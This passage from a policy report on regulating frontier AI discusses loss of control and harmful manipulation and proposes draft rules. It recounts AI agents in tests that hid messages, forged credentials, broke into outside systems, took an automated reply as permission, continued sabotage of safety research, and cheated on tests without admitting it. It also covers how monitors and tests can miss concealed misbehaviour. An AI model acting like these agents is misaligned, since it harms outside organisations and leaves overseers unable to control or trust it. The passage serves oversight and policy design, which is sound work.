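The last two cases are easy to confuse. Suppose the engineer doesn't notice the stolen password for a week. Larkfield could have stopped Next at any time, but didn't know it needed to. A law should count this as loss of control if the model could have done serious harm in that week, because being able to stop a model doesn't protect anyone if the developer doesn't know there is a problem.

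The definition shouldn't depend on why the model took the action. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls unsanctioned actions like these "genie behavior", after the genie who grants a wish in a way the person never wanted. Next could steal a password without any aims of its own if it had an assigned goal and too little regard for the limits on how to reach it.

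### Four legal wordings

| Text | Wording | Harm required | What it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and FRONTIER Act, catastrophic risk | the model evades the control of its developer or user | a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | what the developer must assess |
| FRONTIER Act, incident | "Loss of control of such model" | none | what it must report |
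| SB 53 and Anthropic's proposal, incident | loss of control that causes death or bodily injury | one injury is enough | what it must report |
| EU Code, systemic risk | people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | none | what it must assess |

The American definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its user's control. If a customer's agent ignored an order to stop, it would have evaded the customer's control even if Larkfield could still shut it down. The incident clauses don't specify whose control must be lost.

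The incident trigger in the U.S. House of Representatives text could be too broad or too narrow, depending on how officials read it. If it covers every agent that exceeds its instructions, a large developer might have to file several reports a week. If it covers only a model that nobody can shut down, there may never have been a reportable incident.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the most important test of these wordings. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the attack to May, when the company was training research models that it never planned to release. AI agents, each a copy of a model working on its own task, found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, although OpenAI had allowed neither. An internal team saw some of this in late May.

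By 4 July, the agents had overloaded an internal service and caused an outage. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day and rebuilt the service, but the leaders of the response didn't know about the agents' message board or understand what it meant. The company then resumed its cybersecurity tests. Within days the agents were communicating again, and some that were stuck on a difficult hacking test began looking for answers in other companies' systems. On 11 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems. One agent described the attack in its written reasoning as "arguably unauthorized".

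Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, after agents had also attacked OpenAI's internal networks. OpenAI linked the two incidents on 20 July and notified Hugging Face and the public on 21 July.

The attack on Hugging Face wasn't misuse, since nobody had told the agents to carry it out. It was more than a malfunction, because the agents worked towards their goal for days. They clearly exceeded their instructions. If being unaware of the attack counts as losing control, OpenAI had also lost control of the agents for at least eight days. OpenAI said in its first statement about the attack that it had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards to measure their maximum capabilities, so the case is weak evidence about how the same models would behave in a product with normal protections.

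Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. There is little independent evidence on those signs. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, which excludes what OpenAI's staff saw in May and most of the later attack on OpenAI's own networks.

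### Who would have had to report it

The table applies each text as if it had been in force and had covered the models involved.

| Text | Does loss of control require a report? | Other grounds | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | no, because nobody was hurt | possibly deception | 4 August | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Anthropic's proposal | no, for the same reason | possibly deception | 4 August | a designated federal agency |
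| FRONTIER Act | probably | possibly deception | between about the end of May and 23 July | the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| EU Code | not by itself | a serious cybersecurity breach | 25 July | the AI Office |

The deception clause in the three American texts excludes tests designed to provoke deception. OpenAI designed its test to provoke hacking, and the agents hid messages and forged credentials, so an official could argue that the clause applied. OpenAI could answer that breaking a control isn't the same as deceiving the people who run it, and that an attack with no injuries doesn't show the increased catastrophic risk that the clause requires. The Next Web relayed Politico's report that the attack fell outside SB 53's rules.

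The EU's AI Act may not cover the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI never put it on the market. But OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, which it does sell, had reproduced one of the attacks and copied private test data. That gives the AI Office a better claim to a report.

Most of the deadlines in the table are counted from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in. If that is the right start date, none of the laws would have sped up disclosure, because OpenAI told the public the next day.

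The FRONTIER Act could have made a difference if its reporting period had started earlier. The Act gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident, starting when the developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that the incident has happened. If OpenAI had learned enough by 5 July, it would have had to report by 8 July, three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. If the team's observations in late May were enough, the report would have been due around the end of May.

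A prompt report might still not have prevented the attack, because on 8 July it would have come from people who thought they were dealing with an overloaded service. The bill requires a report to give only the date, the reason the event counts as an incident, whether it involved internal use, and other relevant information. But having to explain whether they had lost control of a model might have led the responders to ask the team that had seen the agents' messages. The law should therefore start the reporting period when anyone responsible for the model or its security knows the relevant facts, even if their managers don't.

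None of these incident clauses requires the developer to tell the victim. After disclosing the attack, Hugging Face went five days without knowing who was responsible. A duty to warn the owner of any system that a model has entered would have required almost no effort from OpenAI, and could matter more than the report to government.

#### Other incidents in 2026

The attack wasn't an isolated case. AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten of the runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities to get malicious code accepted into an open-source project. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

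These counts can't show that Mythos 5 is more likely to do this than Sol unless we know how many of the 122 runs each model had. OpenAI also notes, in its account of Sol's two actions, that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use the internet. It is hard to say that an agent exceeded its instructions when they didn't cover what it did, though few people would take that omission as permission to invent identities.

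The case shows another gap in the American texts. AISI was using the models but isn't a developer, so it would have no duty to report. Anthropic and OpenAI would have to decide whether an agent that escaped an outside tester counted as a loss of control of their model.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) lists two more cases. Claude models got into three organisations' systems during Anthropic's tests because someone had mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet. In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and read non-public files. Nobody is known to have been hurt in either case, so neither would have met the loss-of-control triggers in SB 53 and Anthropic's proposal.

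### The call for containment rules

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Reps. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* that the bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. According to the newsletter *Thinking Outside the Box*, the largest developers would have to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models. They would also have to report certain incidents and preserve the model's weights and activity records for investigators.

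A shutdown switch wouldn't have helped much in July, because OpenAI could already stop the test runs. It began doing so on 19 July, the day its monitoring raised the alarm, but it had taken eight days to notice that something was wrong. The duty to preserve records is more useful, since investigators need those records to find out when a developer first had evidence of a problem.

Other proposals come closer to addressing the cause. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that Rep. Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add model containment to the bill. Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, argues that OpenAI itself chose the test, its objectives and which safeguards to leave off, so decisions like these need legally enforceable standards. That is a good argument for minimum standards,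 but it doesn't settle what they should be.

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes measures the company has adopted since July: stricter isolation, monitoring of everything the model does and writes, and an alignment test (a check of whether the model behaves as intended) that a model must pass before staff can use it. An agency could require isolation and monitoring now. The alignment test is harder to specify in a rule because it depends on evidence about what a model tends to do.

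### Can it, does it, and would anything stop it?

A risk report can include three kinds of evidence on loss of control. Capability tests measure whether a model could escape or cause harm if it tried, propensity tests measure how often it tries, and safeguard tests measure how often the developer would stop it in time.

Suppose Larkfield's engineers give Next 100,000 long tasks a year. Next tries something seriously out of bounds in 1 task in 1,000, half of its attempts would succeed without safeguards, and the monitors miss 5% of those. Larkfield should then expect

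100,000 × 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 2.5 successful incidents a year

All of these inputs are uncertain, but propensity is usually the most uncertain. If Larkfield ran 300 tests, a model that misbehaves in 1% of tasks would still have about a 5% chance of making no attempts in any of them. At a 1% propensity, the expected number of incidents is 25 a year. Larkfield would need about 3,000 tests without an attempt to rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence.

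The multiplication also assumes that the monitors catch every kind of attempt equally well. If Next hides its most harmful attempts, the monitors will miss a larger share of those than of the others.

A model's capabilities alone are weak evidence of how it will behave. Astra's success on AISI's hardened network shows that it could break into many systems if it tried, but AISI had given it the goal of breaking in. AISI needed a different kind of test to learn whether Astra would attack something without permission.

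### Astra's attacks in simulation

AISI published the results of such a test on 28 September. The agents had a cybersecurity task, and AISI counted how often they carried out a supply-chain attack on software outside that task's scope. A supply-chain attack plants harmful code in software that other people will install. According to Help Net Security, Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none.

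The test conditions matter as much as the percentages. AISI's paper, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), explains that another AI system simulated the outside world, so no real software was at risk. Most runs began with a summary of earlier work that the agent had supposedly done, which let AISI study the later stages of a long task without running all of it. Similar summaries had contributed to AISI's own incident in July. Astra ran with maximum reasoning and its cyber safeguards off. AISI thinks those safeguards would probably have blocked much of the behaviour.

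AISI chose situations in which earlier models had misbehaved, so the 29.2% is not the rate at which Astra attacks people in ordinary use. The comparison with Sol is more informative because both models faced the same situations.

Even the comparison mixes willingness with skill, because AISI counted completed attacks. Suppose two of Larkfield's models each attempt an attack in 30% of runs. If one succeeds in a fifth of its attempts and the other in nearly all of them, they will complete attacks in about 6% and 29% of runs, even though they are equally willing. Skill may not explain the whole difference between Astra and Sol, since AISI also found that Astra was more likely to take part in various unsanctioned activities, such as using fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. A developer should report attempts and completions separately.

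Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A lawyer could argue that the instructions in those runs were ambiguous. That argument is weaker for the later runs. AISI had rewritten the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target.

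#### Why OpenAI's own tests gave a better result

The LessWrong post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* does, however, collect results from OpenAI's tests that show improvement. In a trap modelled on the July test, the rate of misbehaviour fell from 55.4% for Sol to zero for Astra. Obedience to harmful instructions from other agents on a message board fell from 52% to zero. In realistic work settings the improvement was only two- or threefold, and the less serious kinds of misbehaviour were about as common as before.

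According to the post, OpenAI trained away the specific behaviour that had embarrassed it but left the underlying problem in place. This fits the pattern, but it is also possible that training works best on flagrant cases or that Astra recognised the traps. On any of these explanations, a test based on a famous incident becomes weaker evidence once the developer has trained its next model with that incident in mind. AISI similarly notes that its own method can find repeats of known failures but not failures that no earlier model has shown.

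### When a model recognises the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, just as a driver slows down near a speed camera. It may also behave worse, because an agent that works out that its targets are simulated has less reason to avoid attacking them. AISI names this awareness as the main limitation of its Astra results, and it could bias them in either direction. The real incidents in July show that models also behave this way on the live internet, so awareness of a simulation can't explain all of this behaviour.

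One answer is to make tests more realistic. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly and colleagues (2026) built a test environment and varied the type of work, how much independence the model had and whether it faced replacement. None of the tested models could reliably tell records of these tests from records of real use. This is good evidence that realistic tests are possible, but only for those models and scenarios, and a later model may notice something that these models missed.

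AISI has tested whether models sabotage safety research, including whether they continue sabotage that has already begun. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7. AISI asks readers to interpret the figures cautiously, because models increasingly recognise tests and the scenarios cover only some kinds of misbehaviour.

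Developers also read the reasoning that models write while working through a task. In the Hugging Face case, this reasoning revealed a great deal, including agents discussing whether an attack was allowed. But OpenAI reread it with monitors it had improved after learning what to look for. Good performance on a known incident doesn't show that a monitor would have caught it at the time.

A model's written reasoning can also leave out important information. Every model that AISI checked for cheating on tests tried to cheat. The models often didn't mention this in their reasoning, and they didn't reliably admit it when asked. Developers can accidentally make this worse. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that penalising a model for suspicious reasoning could teach it to cheat without writing about it. If suspicious reasoning becomes less common, the model may be behaving better, or its reasoning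 may have become less informative. A risk report should disclose whether the developer trained the model on the same signals that its monitors use.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Anthropic's proposal treats automated research and development as a separate category of risk. Part of the risk is a form of loss of control, because if Next helps to build its successor, it could introduce faults that nobody notices or weaken the tests meant to find them. The other part is speed, because even a perfectly obedient Next could help Larkfield develop dangerous abilities faster than its staff or the government could prepare for them.

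Anthropic's own threshold is a sustained doubling, caused by AI, in the pace of AI progress. Its models hadn't met it as of the August risk report. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company added an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The figure was 26% for August, up from under 1% in February.

The index can't show how close Anthropic is to a doubling, because the same 26% is consistent with different research speeds. Suppose the work that Claude leads used to take 26% of the company's research time and now takes none. If people do the rest at the same speed as before, research is 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. If AI also helps people do the rest one and a half times as fast, the total time falls to 0.74 ÷ 1.5, or 49% of what it was, and research speed has doubled. Progress may also speed up less than research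 does, because many experiments have to wait for computing power.

Anthropic acknowledges that it also used its own models to make the ratings. A developer may want a high score to impress investors or a low one to stay under a threshold. Honest staff can also be wrong. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, but believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. Those tools are now out of date, so the result isn't a guide to today's productivity, but it is still a good reason not to rely on staff surveys.

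Larkfield could better measure AI's effect on its research by randomly assigning 5% of its research tasks to teams without the newest model and having an outside evaluator compare the results. This would slow a small part of its work and would miss any benefit that appears only when a whole company uses AI. But it would separate the effect of AI from the effect of hiring more people or buying more chips, which counting finished projects can't do.

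A law should list automated research separately from loss of control in the risk report, because a developer with obedient models could otherwise leave out how much they speed up research. But the law should not class automated research as a kind of catastrophe. Treating a doubling of research speed as a harm in itself would penalise a company for being productive, and would apply to work on safer models as well as on dangerous ones. A doubling should lead to more frequent reports and a review of every other threshold.

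### A rule without an agreed test

An agency's rule on loss of control could read as follows:

1. A developer has lost control of a model if it can't reliably direct, correct or stop the model. It has also lost control if it doesn't know that the model is acting outside its instructions in a way that could cause serious harm. Nobody need have been hurt.
2. The developer must test whether the model, with its safeguards off, can escape its environment or avoid monitoring. It must run these tests in isolation from the internet.
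3. The developer must report how often the model attempts forbidden actions and how often it completes them, with the number of runs and the exact conditions. The tests must include tasks that are impossible to complete honestly. The agency must supply some scenarios that the developer hasn't seen.
4. The developer must give separate results for runs in which the model showed signs of recognising a test. It must disclose any training that could make the model's written reasoning less informative.
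5. Unless the model clearly lacks the ability to cause serious harm, the developer must assume that it will try. It must secretly run agents told to break the rules among its ordinary work, with harmless targets. It must then report how many its monitors caught, how long they took and what the agents had done by then.
6. If a model enters an outside system without permission, the developer must tell the agency within 72 hours and warn the system's owner immediately. It must count and describe lesser cases in its next risk report.
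7. The developer must estimate how much AI speeds up its own research, using a comparison that an outside evaluator has checked. It must publish an update within 30 days of finding a sustained doubling.

Point 3 includes impossible tasks because of the July attack. The hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent that can't succeed honestly has the most to gain from cheating, so a test with only solvable tasks would miss the situation most likely to cause trouble.

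Point 6 keeps the number of urgent reports manageable. At the rate in the earlier example, Next would attempt something seriously out of bounds about 100 times a year. An official who received two urgent reports a week from Larkfield alone might soon stop reading them closely. The yearly total is still useful, because a rise could be the first sign that a new model behaves worse.

The rule above requires developers to describe their tests for loss of control well enough for others to criticise them. It doesn't set a pass mark for propensity. Developers could object that no agreed test exists, so a law can't fairly require one. This is a strong objection to a pass mark, but not to a requirement to describe tests of a kind developers already run. If Congress had banned any model that completed an out-of-scope attack in more than 10% of runs, the result would have depended on which scenarios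 the tester chose.

The rule relies most on point 5, which doesn't require anyone to know what a model tends to do. Larkfield can measure whether its monitors catch a rogue agent in ten minutes or eight days, even if it doesn't know how often Next would go rogue by itself.

These drills can overstate how well the monitors work, because an agent told to misbehave may be clumsier than one that has learned to hide its misbehavior. As models improve, a developer may also no longer be able to show that its safeguards would stop a model that kept trying to get around them. It would then have to rely on evidence about propensity, the weakest of the three kinds, or keep the model away from work where an escape could do serious harm. The rule should require the latter until better tests exist.

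## Writing expectations on harmful manipulation

Harmful manipulation is the only one of the EU code's four risks that SB 53, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's proposal all leave out. It is also hard to define, because teachers, advertisers and politicians try to change people's minds too, mostly in harmless ways.

### What separates manipulation from persuasion

Philosophers mostly distinguish rational persuasion, coercion and manipulation by how the influence works. Someone who persuades rationally offers reasons and lets the other person judge them. Someone who coerces removes the acceptable options, for example with a threat. Joseph Raz observed that manipulation interferes with how a person chooses but leaves their options alone. Deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief, is one way to manipulate someone, but it is also possible to do so by exploiting guilt or fear without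 saying anything false.

Scholars agree less about what the interference consists of. Robert Noggle thinks a manipulator tries to put someone in a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or an emotion that the situation doesn't justify. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. Michael Klenk argues that manipulation isn't always hidden. He thinks it is always careless, because the manipulator wants a result and doesn't care whether the method helps the other person see good reasons for it.

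Klenk's account suits AI best, because a company that trains a chatbot to keep people talking selects for whatever tactics work, even if nobody planned them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), describes manipulation as deliberately bypassing or weakening a person's ability to reason. A law should drop "deliberately", since nobody can prove what a model intended. It could say that a model manipulates people if it changes their beliefs or actions by bypassing or weakening their ability to weigh reasons, whether or not anyone meant it to. The manipulation is harmful if it leaves them or others significantly worse off.

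Suppose a woman asks Larkfield's Pro about a planned tram line, and Pro gives her twelve true arguments for it and none against. If she asked for the best case for the tram, this is persuasion, because she knows she is hearing one side. If she asked for balanced advice, Pro has led her to believe there is little to say against the tram. Pro's answer is the same in both cases, so an official can't classify the answer without seeing her question and any hidden instructions Pro had.

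**A flattering companion bot.** A small company's companion bot, built on Mini, praises its user constantly and, when he tries to log off, writes that it will be lonely. He knows that it is a program and that the company earns more if he stays, so the influence isn't clearly hidden. But it works by making him feel guilty without reason, so it meets the definition of manipulation. Whether it is harmful depends on how it affects him. An occasional compliment does no damage, but talking him out of seeing his friends might.

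Suppose a political campaign uses Pro to write a different message to each of a million voters, and every sentence is true. This is manipulation if the campaign picks out anxious people and dwells on a remote danger, or if it poses as a million friendly neighbours. Tailoring alone isn't manipulation, since a good doctor also explains an illness differently to a child and to a colleague. An official who read a single message might find nothing wrong, so the definition has to apply to the campaign as a whole.

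### Can AI out-persuade people?

The largest study of AI persuasion is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In it, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Models told simply to be persuasive moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and models told to use facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Giving a model personal information about the user added less than half a point, so tailored messages may be less dangerous than many people fear. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

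*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy before and after a typed conversation, which usually lasted about 14 minutes. The researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

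| Human persuaders | Change in opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters were highly accomplished and well supported. All had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

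The AI won largely because it could write more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37.

Most of this looks like persuasion, since the AI gave people reasons. But nobody can check 37 claims in 14 minutes, and participants were very bad at noticing false ones. False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. Hearing so many claims could therefore weaken people's ability to weigh reasons, but the experiments can't show how much of the AI's lead came from that.

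The effects also faded. Among participants who replied to a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. These results all come from paid volunteers who agreed to talk to a stranger, whereas most people can ignore a political message.

### From a changed opinion to a changed act

People can change their minds about a policy without acting on it, so in the fourth experiment Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant £1 and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The experiment compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Relative to a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6p and Claude by 21.3p.

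That is more than three times as much, but the ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. Canvassers also usually talk to people aloud, so they were probably less effective when typing. When participants got another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could get people to sign real petitions. It counted only people who went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

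The versions of the AI that changed opinions the most weren't the ones that got the most signatures. Using facts about the issue was one of the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. Opinions moved mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. The first experiment compared only 15 versions, so it can't rule out a moderate correlation (about 0.5) between the two effects. The results are still a good reason to measure both, because a developer that tested only opinions could miss a model that is very good at getting sympathetic people to act.

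### Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments

Akbulut and colleagues came closer to testing manipulation itself. They asked 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India to make choices about public policy, investments or health supplements. Some read information cards that favoured one side, while the others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of steering them to one side. The researchers told the model either to use manipulative techniques or to pursue its goal without deceiving anyone.

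The percentages below are calculated from the counts in the study. The first three rows include only people who initially leaned the other way.

| Outcome | Cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched sides on a policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Switched investment fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Switched health supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Gave up some of their bonus for a policy group | 12% | 15% | 15% |
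| Invested a bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Gave up some of their bonus for a supplement trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model changed people's choices more easily than it got them to spend money. Only the investment results show a clear effect on spending, and the other two spending differences could be due to chance. Results in India differed from those in the UK and US in most comparisons, so a test in one country may not reliably predict results in another.

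The researchers also checked the policy conversations for eight manipulative techniques, such as false urgency and appeals to fear or guilt. These appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model was told to manipulate and 8.8% when it was not. More manipulation didn't make significantly more people switch sides on policy, though it did on health supplements. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with fewer changes of mind.

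Neither measurement is enough by itself, because people may change their minds after hearing a good argument, and a model can use a manipulative technique that fails. The 8.8% also doesn't account for the model hiding its goal. Both versions did this, even in replies with none of the eight techniques, so both did what Pro did to the woman who wanted balanced advice about the tram.

Counting the techniques is unreliable too. Another AI did the counting, and it was right 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% on a harder set. On a small sample of the harder examples, outside experts agreed with it only slightly more than they would have by chance, and the experts agreed even less with ordinary people. A regulator couldn't fairly fine a company based on such a count.

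### Should a safety law cover manipulation?

The EU code gives manipulation the same standing as cyberattacks because manipulation can undermine democratic processes and fundamental rights. Bengio and colleagues also list influence and manipulation alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons as risks from malicious use. Google DeepMind added a threshold for manipulation in September 2025. A model reaches it if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, enough to cause additional expected harm at a severe scale.

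OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, after tracking it in the first version. OpenAI said it would deal with the problem through its rules for how models behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of influence operations. The new framework covers only risks that could cause severe harm and whose effects would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Persuasion fits those criteria poorly because it usually works slowly.

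Anthropic gives no reason for omitting manipulation, but the experiments suggest that it meets one of the company's criteria, since current models could plausibly do it. The case that the harm is difficult to reverse is weaker, because most of the measured change in opinion disappeared within months. But an election result still stands, and savings sent to a swindler are still gone, after the victims change their minds back. Nobody has yet tested what happens when people talk to a persuasive model every day.

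The best argument for leaving manipulation out of a law on frontier developers is that small models can manipulate people too. In the 2025 study, a method for choosing the most persuasive reply raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. Llama 3.1 8B took about 7.5 × 10²³ operations to train, less than a hundredth of the American threshold. Anyone planning a covert campaign could avoid the law by using a model like that.

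However, the largest developers have far more reach. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, and a few companies decide what instructions those chatbots follow. A slight bias in one of these chatbots could affect more people than a very persuasive model with few users. Reach is therefore a better reason to cover the largest developers than how persuasive their models are.

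Letting officials judge political persuasion is also worrying, because a government could call a chatbot manipulative for arguing well for the opposition. American free-speech law may limit even a duty to report. Legislation should therefore require developers to measure manipulation, but not give the agency power to block a model because of what it persuades people to believe.

Some manipulation already counts as a risk of losing control. Larkfield would have to consider that risk if Next persuaded an engineer to give it a password, or persuaded its auditors to ignore a warning sign. Anthropic's list would cover these cases but not a model that misleads the public.

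### Why a single-incident threshold misses it

Manipulation can do as much harm as the American definition of catastrophic risk requires without any single incident that an investigator could identify.

Suppose a health chatbot talks some of its two million users out of taking their medicine, and 200 more of them die in a year than otherwise would have. That is four times the 50 deaths in the definition, but they happen separately, in different homes and hospitals, and might go unnoticed. If 20,000 of those users would have died that year anyway, the yearly total would typically vary by about 141 (the square root of 20,000) through chance alone, so an extra 200 deaths would be hard to distinguish from normal variation.

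An election fits the definition even less well. Suppose a hidden instruction makes Pro favour one candidate, 600,000 voters discuss the election with it, and one in a hundred changes their vote. Those 6,000 votes could decide a close race without hurting anyone. The one-in-a-hundred rate is invented, because the experiments measured changes in agreement on a scale, not changes in votes.

Congress would do better to leave the definition alone and give manipulation its own heading in the risk report, as with automated research. Removing the words "single incident" from the definition wouldn't cover the election, and it could make the total harm from a popular chatbot's ordinary medical mistakes count as a catastrophe.

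### A rule for manipulation

An agency's rule could read as follows:

1. The developer must test the model in conversations about health, money and politics, in each of its main markets. It must also test any use as a companion that it promotes or allows. The model must have a hidden goal in these tests, and some versions must have instructions to manipulate. On political questions, it must argue for each side equally often.
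2. The developer must compare the model with a neutral conversation and with skilled people who make the same case in a similar amount of time. It may add other comparisons.
3. The developer must measure changes in opinion and at least one real but harmless act, such as a small donation. It must measure both again after at least three months.
4. The developer must check a sample of the model's factual claims and report how many are false. It must also report how often the model uses manipulative techniques, and have outside experts check a sample of those judgments.
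5. The developer must estimate how many people have such conversations with its models in six months, and how many come back every day. It must say who can give the models instructions that users don't see.
6. After release, the developer must look for covert campaigns and for products that pressure people to keep talking. It must report how many it found and roughly how many people they reached.
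7. The developer must publish the results under a separate heading in its risk report, without publishing anyone's conversations. The agency may set the methods but may not restrict a model because of the opinions it expresses.

Everyone in these tests must agree to take part and learn the truth afterwards, as in Google DeepMind's study.

Point 1 requires several versions because the choice of instructions can change the result. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that telling GPT-4.1 to rely on information cut its persuasive effect by about a quarter, while the same instruction made Claude Sonnet 4 slightly more persuasive. A developer that tested only one instruction could understate how persuasive its model can be.

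The comparison in point 2 matters just as much. Chen and colleagues also tested models against a real campaign video about immigration. The models raised support by 20 percentage points and the video by 13.5. But the conversations with models ran about seven turns, while the video lasted no more than a minute. That comparison is fair for a campaign deciding how to spend its money, but it doesn't show whether a model argues better than a person would in the same conversation.

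These tests would be much cheaper than a laboratory trial in biology. Suppose 34% of people sign a petition after a neutral chat. A developer would need about 1,450 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 39%. Paying them all £12 an hour for half an hour would cost about £17,400. Skilled human persuaders and follow-up surveys would cost more, but Larkfield could easily afford them.

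Point 5 is necessary because two equally persuasive models can pose very different risks. If only 6,000 voters had discussed the election with Pro, the same hidden instruction would have moved about 60 votes.

Point 6 would reduce people's privacy, since Larkfield would have to look for patterns in what they tell its models. Larkfield can limit this by starting with signs that don't require reading conversations, such as one customer running thousands of accounts. It can't monitor a model whose weights it has published, and it should say so in the report.

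### The European ban

Unlike the EU code, Article 5 of the AI Act bans some manipulation outright, and has done so since February 2025. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if the techniques seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also prohibits the harmful exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Companies can face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

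| Case | AI Act ban | The rule above | American catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| True but one-sided answer to a request for balance | unlikely without significant harm | covered in tests | no |
| Companion bot that plays on guilt | possible if significant harm is likely | tested if the developer promotes or allows such use | no |
| Mass campaign by false neighbours | possible, but the harm may be hard to prove | developer must look for it and report it | no |

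The ban has no compute threshold or minimum number of victims, so it could apply to the small company behind the companion bot even if only one user came to serious harm. The rule above would place duties only on Larkfield, which supplied the model. A country that adopted the rule without a ban would still need consumer protection law to deal with the company that built the bot.

However, the ban doesn't require anyone to measure how manipulative a model is. Someone has to notice the harm and connect it to the technique, which would be very difficult with 200 scattered deaths. Test results could give an investigator a reason to look at a product before anyone complained, but they wouldn't prove a breach, because an experiment with a £1 donation can't show that a product caused significant harm to a particular person.

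## Redaction, outside review and penalties

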